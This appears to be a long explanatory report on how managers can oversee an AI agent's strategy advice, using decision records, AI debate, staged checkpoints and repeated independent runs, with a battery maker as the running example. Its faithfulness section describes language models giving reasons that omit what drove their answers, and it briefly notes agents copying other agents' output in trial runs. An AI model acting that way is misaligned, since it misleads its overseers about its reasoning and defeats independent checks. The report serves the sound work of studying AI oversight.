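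3. Put the explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and ask how well the item fits each explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't distinguish between them.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove the explanation. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few most important items were wrong.
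7. Report how likely all the explanations are, and why the analyst rejected the others.
8. Name future events that would show that the conclusion needs to change.

| Evidence | Lasting demand | Temporary subsidy | Distributors' stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals shipped 40% more packs | + | + | + |
| Shipments barely rose in regions without the subsidy | − | + | − |
| Households installed 35% more packs | + | + | − |

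The 40% increase fits every hypothesis, so the agent removes it at step 4. The subsidy has no minuses and ranks first, but only because of the regional figures. If those are wrong, lasting demand ranks equally high. For step 8, the agent could name shipments in the six months after the subsidy ends as something to watch.

A lack of evidence for an explanation doesn't by itself rule it out. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, US intelligence had reported no sign that India would test soon. Heuer argues that analysts should have asked whether they would be likely to see preparations if India was hiding them.

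### Does the matrix improve judgment?

Counting minuses ignores how likely each explanation was to begin with. Suppose that 70% of such increases in the past came from lasting demand, 20% from subsidies and 10% from stock-building. Suppose also that the regional pattern would appear 30% of the time under lasting demand, 80% under a subsidy and 30% under stock-building, and that the household figures would appear 80%, 80% and 10% of the time. If the two items are otherwise independent, multiplying these figures for each explanation gives:

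- Lasting demand: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.168
- Temporary subsidy: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128
- Distributors' stock: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003

Lasting demand therefore has a 56% chance of being the right explanation and the subsidy 43%, although the subsidy has fewer minuses. Heuer tells analysts to weigh the evidence and not to take their conclusion straight from the matrix, but his method has no step for starting probabilities.

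In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts to use Heuer's method or to work as they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. Only 3 of the 25 analysts using the method took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. The method got more analysts to consider which facts helped tell the tribes apart (20 compared with 8), but it made no clear difference to the answers. Nine of 25 analysts chose the most likely tribe with the method, and 8 of 24 without it.

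*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that the analysts who used the method also gave probabilities that fitted together less well. Their probabilities were marginally less accurate too, though that difference could be due to chance. Karvetski and Mandel then tested 227 Canadian graduates on cases closer to real investigations, with vague wording and informants of varying reliability, and the method gave no advantage on any test of coherence. They also cite an experiment in which people using the method tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. An agent could easily make the same mistake with three news articles that all repeat one market report.

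Heuer designed the method mainly to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for or favour evidence for what one already believes. The evidence that it does so is mixed. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which the method reduced the bias in people without experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, who showed less bias to begin with. That study had only 24 participants. A 2019 study that Karvetski and Mandel cite found no reduction.

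These experiments are a poor test of decision records, though. Dhami and colleagues told even the analysts who weren't using Heuer's method to consider every hypothesis and explain why they rejected the others, so both groups produced something like a record. The experiment shows only that Heuer's method added little to that. The researchers also supplied all four hypotheses, while an agent advising the battery maker has to think of the options itself. The most useful part of a record may be an option the managers had overlooked.

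Older work supports the simpler habit of considering the opposite. A US National Academies report on intelligence analysis explains that people readily find reasons for an explanation they favour, but can also find reasons against it when required to. It describes a procedure that used this ability to help physicians resist hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that it was obvious all along. The physicians had to think of the contrary reasons themselves, and a manager who reads an agent's list of objections may not think as hard.

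### Evidence in place of a recommendation

People often follow AI advice they would do better to ignore. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with help from a language model. But when a physician's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. The model had cited sources for its answers. Explanations may not prevent this either. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the system displayed a visual explanation.

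In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which a person picks an option to examine and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The system may also help the person narrow down the options, but it does not have to recommend one.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this idea by asking 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw an AI prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The second group gave slightly more accurate probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.27 compared with 0.29 (lower is better). When the AI was wrong, the second group chose the same answer as the AI 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the first group. But when the AI was right,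 the second group chose a different answer more often, 24% of the time compared with 18%.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Le and colleagues chose houses so that half the predictions were wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, hiding the prediction would reduce the total number of these mistakes only if the AI was wrong more than about 24% of the time. Below that rate, people would make more mistakes by departing from correct predictions than they avoided by resisting wrong ones. The battery maker doesn't know how often its agent's strategy advice is wrong, so it can't tell whether the trade is worthwhile.

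Evidence presented without a recommendation can also mislead people. In a follow-up experiment, the evidence for one house strongly favoured the wrong price, and every participant chose that price.

A second test was less encouraging. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median. People who could click to see evidence for and against averaged a Brier score of 0.230 (lower is better), compared with 0.200 for those without AI help and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation, but the differences could be due to chance. Only 63% of the people who could click to see the evidence looked at both sides every time.

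Le and colleagues showed participants the evidence, while Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it. The studies also differed in other ways, including the task and the AI model, but this difference matters for the design of a memo. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The battery maker should therefore put the rejected options next to the recommendation, since busy directors may never open an appendix.

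### When AI systems argue opposite sides

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending Miller's idea to several AI systems that argue over the hypotheses. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment, but other researchers have tested a similar arrangement. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

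In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Reading the arguments of two GPT-4o debaters and questioning them raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When people started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end.

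Debate outperformed a single adviser by 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views on COVID-19. Among sceptics, the gain was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. A manager with strong views on expansion may likewise gain little from debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar scientific and technological topics. For each topic, about half the people recruited held a true belief and half a false one. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again made no significant difference. The improvement is large, but every question had two possible answers, so 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

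Combining several people's judgments worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Discussion after reading the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. This suggests that the battery maker's directors should read both cases and vote privately before they talk.

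AI judges gained less reliably from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that has a cheap model read the arguments and pick a winner may therefore get worse answers than if it had asked that model directly.

A full debate may also be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming problems or logic puzzles and another criticise the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument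 made no measurable difference.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. This pattern is plausible but not established, since it rests on only five combinations, and it comes from tasks where objections are easy to confirm. A manager could look up whether a tariff will double in March, but not whether the company's brand is too weak.

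All these experiments used questions with a known right answer. A debate between entering and licensing could be lively and well sourced but still distract the directors from a better third option, such as waiting a year.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The main weakness of a decision record is that an agent can write it after making its choice. The agent can then describe versions of the rejected options so weak that nobody would choose them, or give reasons that had little to do with its choice. Researchers call a stated reason "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer.

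Language models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a series of example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning included that fact only about a quarter of the time. Both results come from older models, so the rates may have changed. But the battery maker's brief could easily contain a hint, such as a sentence about the board's enthusiasm for expansion, that might influence the AI's recommendation without appearing in the record.

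The managers can make straw men less likely by asking for the options before the recommendation. This is weak protection within a single run, because the agent may lean towards an answer as soon as it reads the brief. A safer approach is to have one run list the options and evidence without choosing, then give the list to a fresh run to make the recommendation. The managers could also choose from the list themselves before the agent goes further. The list can still be biased, but the agent wrote it before there was a recommendation to defend.

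Another remedy is to have the AI make the best possible case for the rejected option in a separate run. If this turns up a fact missing from the original record, such as that the local manufacturer already supplies most of the country's retailers, the managers can check it. They should read this case beside an equally long one for entering the market, because a single adviser easily misled people in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

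A persuasive case for licensing is not in itself evidence that licensing is better, because the run had orders to argue for it. A critic that is free to agree can be more informative. Suppose the managers think there is a 40% chance that the recommendation is bad, and that a free critic would object to 80% of bad recommendations and 30% of good ones. An objection then raises the chance that the recommendation is bad to 64%:

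0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.64

If the critic agrees, the chance falls to 16%. An advocate told to object leaves it at 40%, unless its arguments contain something new. Nobody knows a critic's real rates for strategy advice, but the managers can still use the critic for its verdict and the advocate for the facts it turns up.

The most direct test is to change the fact that would supposedly reverse the choice. According to the good entry above, the agent should prefer licensing if expected sales fall below 16,000 packs. The managers can give the original brief to ten fresh runs with expected sales of 20,000 and to ten more with 12,000, without showing any of them the record. If nine of the first ten recommend entering and only two of the second ten do, the sales figure clearly affects the recommendation. If the counts are nine and eight, something else is determining it. They need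 several runs of each kind because an agent can give different answers to the same brief.

The recommendation can still be wrong if the agent passes this test, since an agent can respond consistently to a wrong estimate of costs. The managers can learn more by trying figures closer to the threshold. If the agent switches to licensing at 12,000 packs but still recommends entering at 15,000, it is not following the calculation in its own record, and they should ask it what entering offers besides the profit on each pack.

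## What do intermediate deliverables and human checkpoints catch?

The managers can test a decision record only after the agent has written it. If the agent misread the question at the start, they find out only when the whole memo is finished, and most of it has to be discarded. They may catch the mistake sooner by asking for the work in stages, with checkpoints where the agent waits for a person to review its work so far.

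### Staging the memo

Most open-ended work can go through the same stages: question and scope, sources, an outline or list of options, a draft, and the final version. For the battery maker, the stages before the final memo might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent delivers | What a reviewer can judge | Why it is hard to see in the finished memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and scope | One page on the products, customers and years it will cover | Whether this is the decision the board faces | A thorough answer to a narrower question looks complete |
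| Sources | A dated list, including what it looked for and did not find | Whether an important source is missing or out of date | A figure reads the same whether it comes from a regulator or a sales brochure |
| Options | The options and the evidence for each, with no recommendation | Whether a realistic option is missing | Readers tend to compare only the options they are given |
| Draft | The argument and calculations in plain notes | Whether the conclusion follows | Smooth prose makes a missing step easy to read past |

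Suppose the agent assumes that the company wants to sell batteries to households, when the real opportunity is in warehouses. A sales director could spot the mistake in a minute by reading a one-page scope. It would be harder to spot in a ten-page memo full of household forecasts, because the director would have to notice that warehouses are never mentioned.

The reviewer should know the subject of the stage under review, though deep mastery may not be necessary. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or better. An AI system judged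 both skill and success from the transcripts, so the figures are approximate. The battery maker could have the sales director review the scope and the patent lawyer review the list of patent databases.

### What four reviews are worth

Suppose the memo depends on four choices, one at each stage in the table, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It gets all four right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. A reviewer who catches and corrects 60% of the wrong choices at each stage raises that stage's success rate to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96%, so all four are right 0.96⁴ ≈ 85% of the time.

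| Review | Chance that all four choices end up right |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| At each stage, catching 60% of wrong choices | 85% |
| Once at the end, catching 60% of faulty memos | 86% |
| Once at the end, catching 30% of faulty memos | 76% |

With the same catch rate, one final review does slightly better than four staged ones, because the calculation assumes that a reviewer who recognises a faulty memo corrects all its errors. The benefit of extra checkpoints therefore depends on reviewers noticing more in a single page of scope than in a finished memo, which seems likely. In this example, staging does better whenever a final review would catch less than about 56% of faulty memos.

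Staged reviews also reduce rework. The agent has to redo all four stages if a final review finds that the scope was wrong, but only one if a reviewer catches the error right away. If reviewers catch 60% of errors in both cases, the agent redoes an average of 0.54 stages per memo with a final review and 0.24 with staged reviews.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, measured this kind of saving. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back through the agent's steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything that followed. The researchers then built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the total time, using the agent's chance of an error at each step and the time needed to check work, find errors and redo steps.

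In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Compared with a single check at the end, the model's checkpoints cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%. People checked more often, but each check took 38% less time, and the time spent redoing work fell by 22%. Checkpoints reduced the total time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. For the battery maker, this makes scope the most valuable stage to review.

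The experiment measured speed, not how many errors people overlooked, and the model is based on the assumption that reviewers can recognize an error. Even in the simple tasks that Zhou and colleagues observed first, people could not always do so. One agent booked a hotel that cost slightly more than another but had better transport links, and people struggled to say whether that was an error. Many choices in a market-entry memo are closer to this hard-to-judge case than to a clear error such as a wrong item in a shopping basket.

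### Do people notice a flawed plan?

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that shows the user a plan in ordinary language, lets them edit it, and doesn't start until they accept it. In a laboratory study of a similar system, *Cocoa* (2024), people accepted most of the agent's proposed steps unchanged. The steps may have been good, or people may not have looked closely.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent that planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Three of its plans were sound and three were flawed. Among participants who could read the plans but not edit them, 81–97% trusted each sound plan and 79–97% trusted each flawed one. They seem to have trusted the flawed plans because those plans were tidy and covered most of what the task required.

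Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. One flawed plan put two currency trades into a single step, so the agent made only one of them. Editing raised the success rate on that task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But participants also damaged good plans, and success on an alarm-setting task fell from around 92% to around 79%. Letting people correct the agent while it worked clearly raised success in one task, a trip to Japan, from about 5% to about 22%. It made no clear difference to success in the others. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its error rates are long out of date, but people may still be inclined to trust a plausible plan.

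A reviewer's bad edits can cancel most of the benefit of staging. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier calculation still corrects 60% of wrong choices but also spoils 5% of right ones. Each stage then succeeds 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 91.5% of the time, and all four succeed about 70% of the time, down from 85%. A single final review by the same reviewer would give 83%, because the reviewer has only one chance to spoil something. If the reviewer spoils about 7% of right choices, the four reviews give no benefit. The battery maker's reviewers should state their objection and let the agent answer it before anyone changes the plan.

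Following the agent's steps can also reassure people without helping them find errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each, using the *Magentic-UI* agent. In one task, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants in a later study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had been "reasonable". People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements.

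The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error. The studies had so few participants that they could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the managers would do better to ask for a list of what must be true for the draft to be right than for an account of how carefully the agent worked.

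### Approval fatigue

People also get worse at reviewing when they have to do it often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take a single action. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. So the company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

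The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the result to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. But the decline within sessions is what we would expect if people had begun approving requests by habit.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they seem to give more thought to plans than to single commands. But the plans they reject aren't necessarily the flawed ones. A user may reject a good plan after changing their mind, and participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed plans about as readily as sound ones.

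A run of good work can make reviewers less careful too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short tasks. The researchers planted a silent defect in some tasks, which passed the automatic checks, and a visible one in others, which failed them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they missed 43 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

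Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The result suggests that a reviewer who has just approved a faultless list of sources may be less likely to notice a missing option.

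Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second. They had seen the results of their earlier work in between, although practice may also have helped. The battery maker could give its reviewers similar feedback by occasionally planting a known error in a deliverable and telling the reviewer afterwards whether they found it. Over time, this would also give the company a rough estimate of the catch rate, which the calculation above assumed to be 60%.

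Experienced users rely less on approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests they switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the data don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

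The agent can also decide when to stop. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). Such pauses help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but nothing prompts it to pause when it has confidently misread the scope, so managers still need a fixed checkpoint to catch that error.

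Four checkpoints on one memo are unlikely to tire anyone, but a manager who supervises 15 agents with four checkpoints each has 60 reviews to do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) compares this to the limit on how many employees one manager can supervise. It argues that organisations need to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

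### When sound parts make an unsound whole

Splitting a task into parts that someone can verify does not guarantee that the parts fit together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that an AI system is safe. The papers would make a strong case if they were independent. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory could undermine all ten. A reviewer could approve every paper, each with its uncertainty correctly stated, and still be far too confident that the system is safe.

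The battery maker could make the same mistake. Suppose the memo's estimates of sales, price and the number of retailers each have a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and the company can survive any two of these errors but not all three. If the errors are independent, the chance of all three is 0.2³ = 0.8%, which the board might reasonably accept.

Now suppose all three depend on a government subsidy that has a 15% chance of ending. If it ends, each estimate has a 90% chance of being badly wrong, and if it continues, each has about an 8% chance. Each estimate still fails about 20% of the time overall, so separate reviewers would find nothing to correct. But the chance that all three fail is now:

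0.15 × 0.9³ + 0.85 × 0.08³ ≈ 11%

The risk of disaster is about 14 times what the board thinks it is, although every part of the memo is sound.

To catch this, someone has to review the combination as a separate task. At the draft stage, the managers can ask for a table with the memo's estimates down the side and its assumptions across the top, showing which estimates depend on which assumptions. If one assumption is marked in several rows, the agent should recalculate the whole plan with that assumption false everywhere. This works only for assumptions someone has written down. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some links will remain unknown, and that if an agent is asked to pick out a few key pieces of evidence, the reviewer has to trust its selection instead.

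Some of the parts will also still need judgment, such as deciding how relevant a successful launch in a neighbouring country is to this one. But Bowkis and colleagues consider splitting useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

### Where should the work stop?

Some steps deserve a checkpoint no matter how reliable the agent is. Tomašev and colleagues argue that actions nobody can undo, such as making a financial trade or emailing an outsider, need stricter control than reversible ones, such as drafting that email. If the battery maker's agent writes to a foreign distributor to ask about prices, rivals may soon learn of the company's plans. Such actions are rare, so stopping before each one need not cause approval fatigue. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents using its models were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500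 actions would stop about four times. About half of the sample was software work, so the rate may differ for market research.

For expensive steps, managers can compare the cost of a review with what it is likely to save. Suppose the agent wants to commission a €40,000 customer survey, there is a 10% chance that the survey is aimed at the wrong customers, and a reviewer would notice this 60% of the time. If the company would otherwise have to pay for a new survey, the review saves an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × €40,000 = €2,400, much more than an hour of a manager's time costs. With the same probabilities, a review before a €5 database search would save 30 cents on average.

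The main drawback of a checkpoint is often the wait. If the agent needs an hour for each stage and the managers take a working day to respond, four checkpoints stretch an afternoon's work over most of a week. The managers can shorten the wait by reserving review time in advance.

Managers can also let the agent continue while they read, provided that its next steps are cheap to run and reversible. At the rates in the first calculation, a reviewer would send back only 6% of stages (60% of the 10% that are wrong), so the agent would seldom have to discard what it did in the meantime. Managers who already have a finished draft may be reluctant to reopen the question it answers, so they should leave the draft unopened until they have approved the scope.

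## What does disagreement between independent AI runs reveal?

Every checkpoint takes a reviewer's time, but running the agent again takes mostly computing, so the managers could give the same brief to ten fresh runs and compare the recommendations. The runs are independent only if none of them can see the others' work, and keeping them separate takes some care. Gao and Xiao (2026) ran an experiment with many agents for *When AI Analysts Disagree* and had to isolate each one, because agents in trial runs had found and copied other agents' output.

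Managers can repeat the brief word for word, reword it, or give it to a model from another developer. Exact repeats show how much the answer varies by chance. Rewording shows whether the answer depends on the phrasing, and a second developer's model shows whether it depends on one developer's training.

### Counting votes and grouping meanings

The simplest way to combine several runs is to take a vote. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model solve each problem 40 times and kept the most common final answer. This method, called self-consistency, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They suggested that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer by different routes, while incorrect ones agree less often.

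Voting works only if a program can tell which answers match, and no two memos will match word for word. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They then measured how widely the answers spread over the groups. If p is a group's share of the answers, then:

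semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose six of the battery maker's ten runs recommend entering the market, three recommend licensing the design, and one recommends waiting. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten runs agreed and 2.30 if each gave a different answer. Raising e to the power 0.90 gives about 2.5, so the answers are about as spread out as 2.5 equally common answers would be.

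Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this measure could identify wrong answers to factual questions and maths problems. Given one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one scored as less certain 79% of the time. With a version based on wording alone, rather than meaning, the figure was 69%. The models tested are now old, but delegators can still use the method, including on longer texts. The researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, turned each into questions, and had the model answer them afresh. The managers could similarly ask ten new runs what tariff applies to imported battery packs and check whether the answers match the memo.

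Grouping takes judgment, though. In one case the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful. The managers would have to decide whether "enter" and "enter after a trial in one city" are the same recommendation, which they are not if the board is voting on the full budget.

### Why agreement proves less than disagreement

Two contradictory answers can't both be right. If seven of ten runs produce the answer "enter" and three produce "stay out", then either 30% or 70% of the runs are wrong, assuming the question has a right answer. The managers now know not to rely on a single run. If all ten runs produce "enter", they could all be right or all be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it has learned a common misconception.

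*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 265,000 answers to hard science and maths questions. Models were more often right when their answers agreed, but the link was weak. GPT-4.1, the most consistent model in the main test, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions. Its usual answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a few questions may have had faulty answer keys. But in a smaller test of the newer Claude Opus 4.7, the equivalent figure was still 36%.

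Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options, GPT-4.1's usual answer stayed the same on only 56% of the questions. Ten briefs that all list "enter" first could produce the same kind of false agreement, so the managers should vary the order between runs.

### How many opinions are five runs worth?

Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If n runs have errors with an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent opinions is:

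n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from how averaging reduces noise. Averaging n equally noisy estimates divides the error variance by n if the errors are independent, but only by the smaller number above if they are correlated.

Five runs with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 independent opinions. If each run is wrong 30% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 means that when one run is wrong, another is also wrong 72% of the time. More runs hardly help, since 100 would count as 1.66 opinions and no number could count as more than 1.67.

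*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from or contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation of the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%.

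All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If the models had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. A split vote was still a useful warning, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where the models disagreed.

Rewording the instructions barely changed the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it. Keeping only the best model from each developer didn't help either. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on three such datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This fits Bowkis and colleagues' expectation that AI systems' work will be more correlated than people's, because the systems share training data and methods and are sometimes copies of the same model.

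The battery maker can't calculate the effective number for its own question because it would need runs on many similar questions with known answers. Kohli's estimate stabilized only after about 200 items. The formula also doesn't detect errors that are the same on every question. If every run overestimates the sales of every launch by 20%, the average will be 20% too high, even if the remaining errors are independent.

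### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. Switching to a second leading model may therefore provide a less independent opinion than managers expect.

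A majority vote can reject a right answer that one of the models found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A lone dissenting run's memo is therefore worth reading, especially if it cites a fact that the others missed.

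Models also tend to repeat each other when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared it to a river. They found similar repetition across 100 open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier paper has no human answers for comparison, and that its measure often rates two answers as similar when they express different ideas. But when they tested the time metaphor on 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 answers also used a river.

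Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the models could often produce the less common ideas. Some answers offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the whole set appeared only in those answers. If the managers want to hear about risks they have overlooked, they should probably ask each run for ten risks instead of asking ten runs for one risk each.

Research agents vary much more in the sources they use. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave one commercial agent the same prompt ten times. A typical pair of reports shared only about 12% of the organisations and other names that appeared in either, and about 1% of the sources. If ten memos recommend entry but cite almost entirely different sources, the managers can't tell from the agreement alone whether all the evidence supports entry or the recommendation hardly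 depends on the evidence.

### The same data, different conclusions

Scientists have run similar experiments with people for years, giving many teams the same data and question. The first two rows of the table are human studies, one led by Raphael Silberzahn and the other by Nate Breznau. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) and a study by Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with AI agents.

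| Study | Question | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn, 29 teams (2018) | Do football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players? | 20 teams found significant evidence and 9 did not |
| Breznau, 73 teams (2022) | A question about immigration and social policy | Teams disagreed even on the direction of the effect |
| Bertran and colleagues, AI agents | Does watching more TV news go with a tighter link between people's ideology and their policy views? | Estimates ranged from negative to positive |
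| Gao and Xiao, 150 AI agents | How did trading volume in a US stock fund change from 2015 to 2024? | Typically up 6.1% a year on one measure and down 4.6% on another |

In the last row, agents that measured volume in dollars found growth, and agents that counted shares found a decline. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents, and those that made the same choice got almost the same result. Most of the disagreement came from the question not defining "volume", and little of it came from careless work.

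Agents vary less when the task leaves them few decisions to make. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for the same forecast three times in each of 6,075 cases, and the three answers were nearly identical. By contrast, in *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents had to draw a yes-or-no conclusion from simulated financial data. For three of the models, two runs on the same data disagreed 12% to 20% of the time. Runs of a fourth, Qwen3-32B, disagreed considerably more often.

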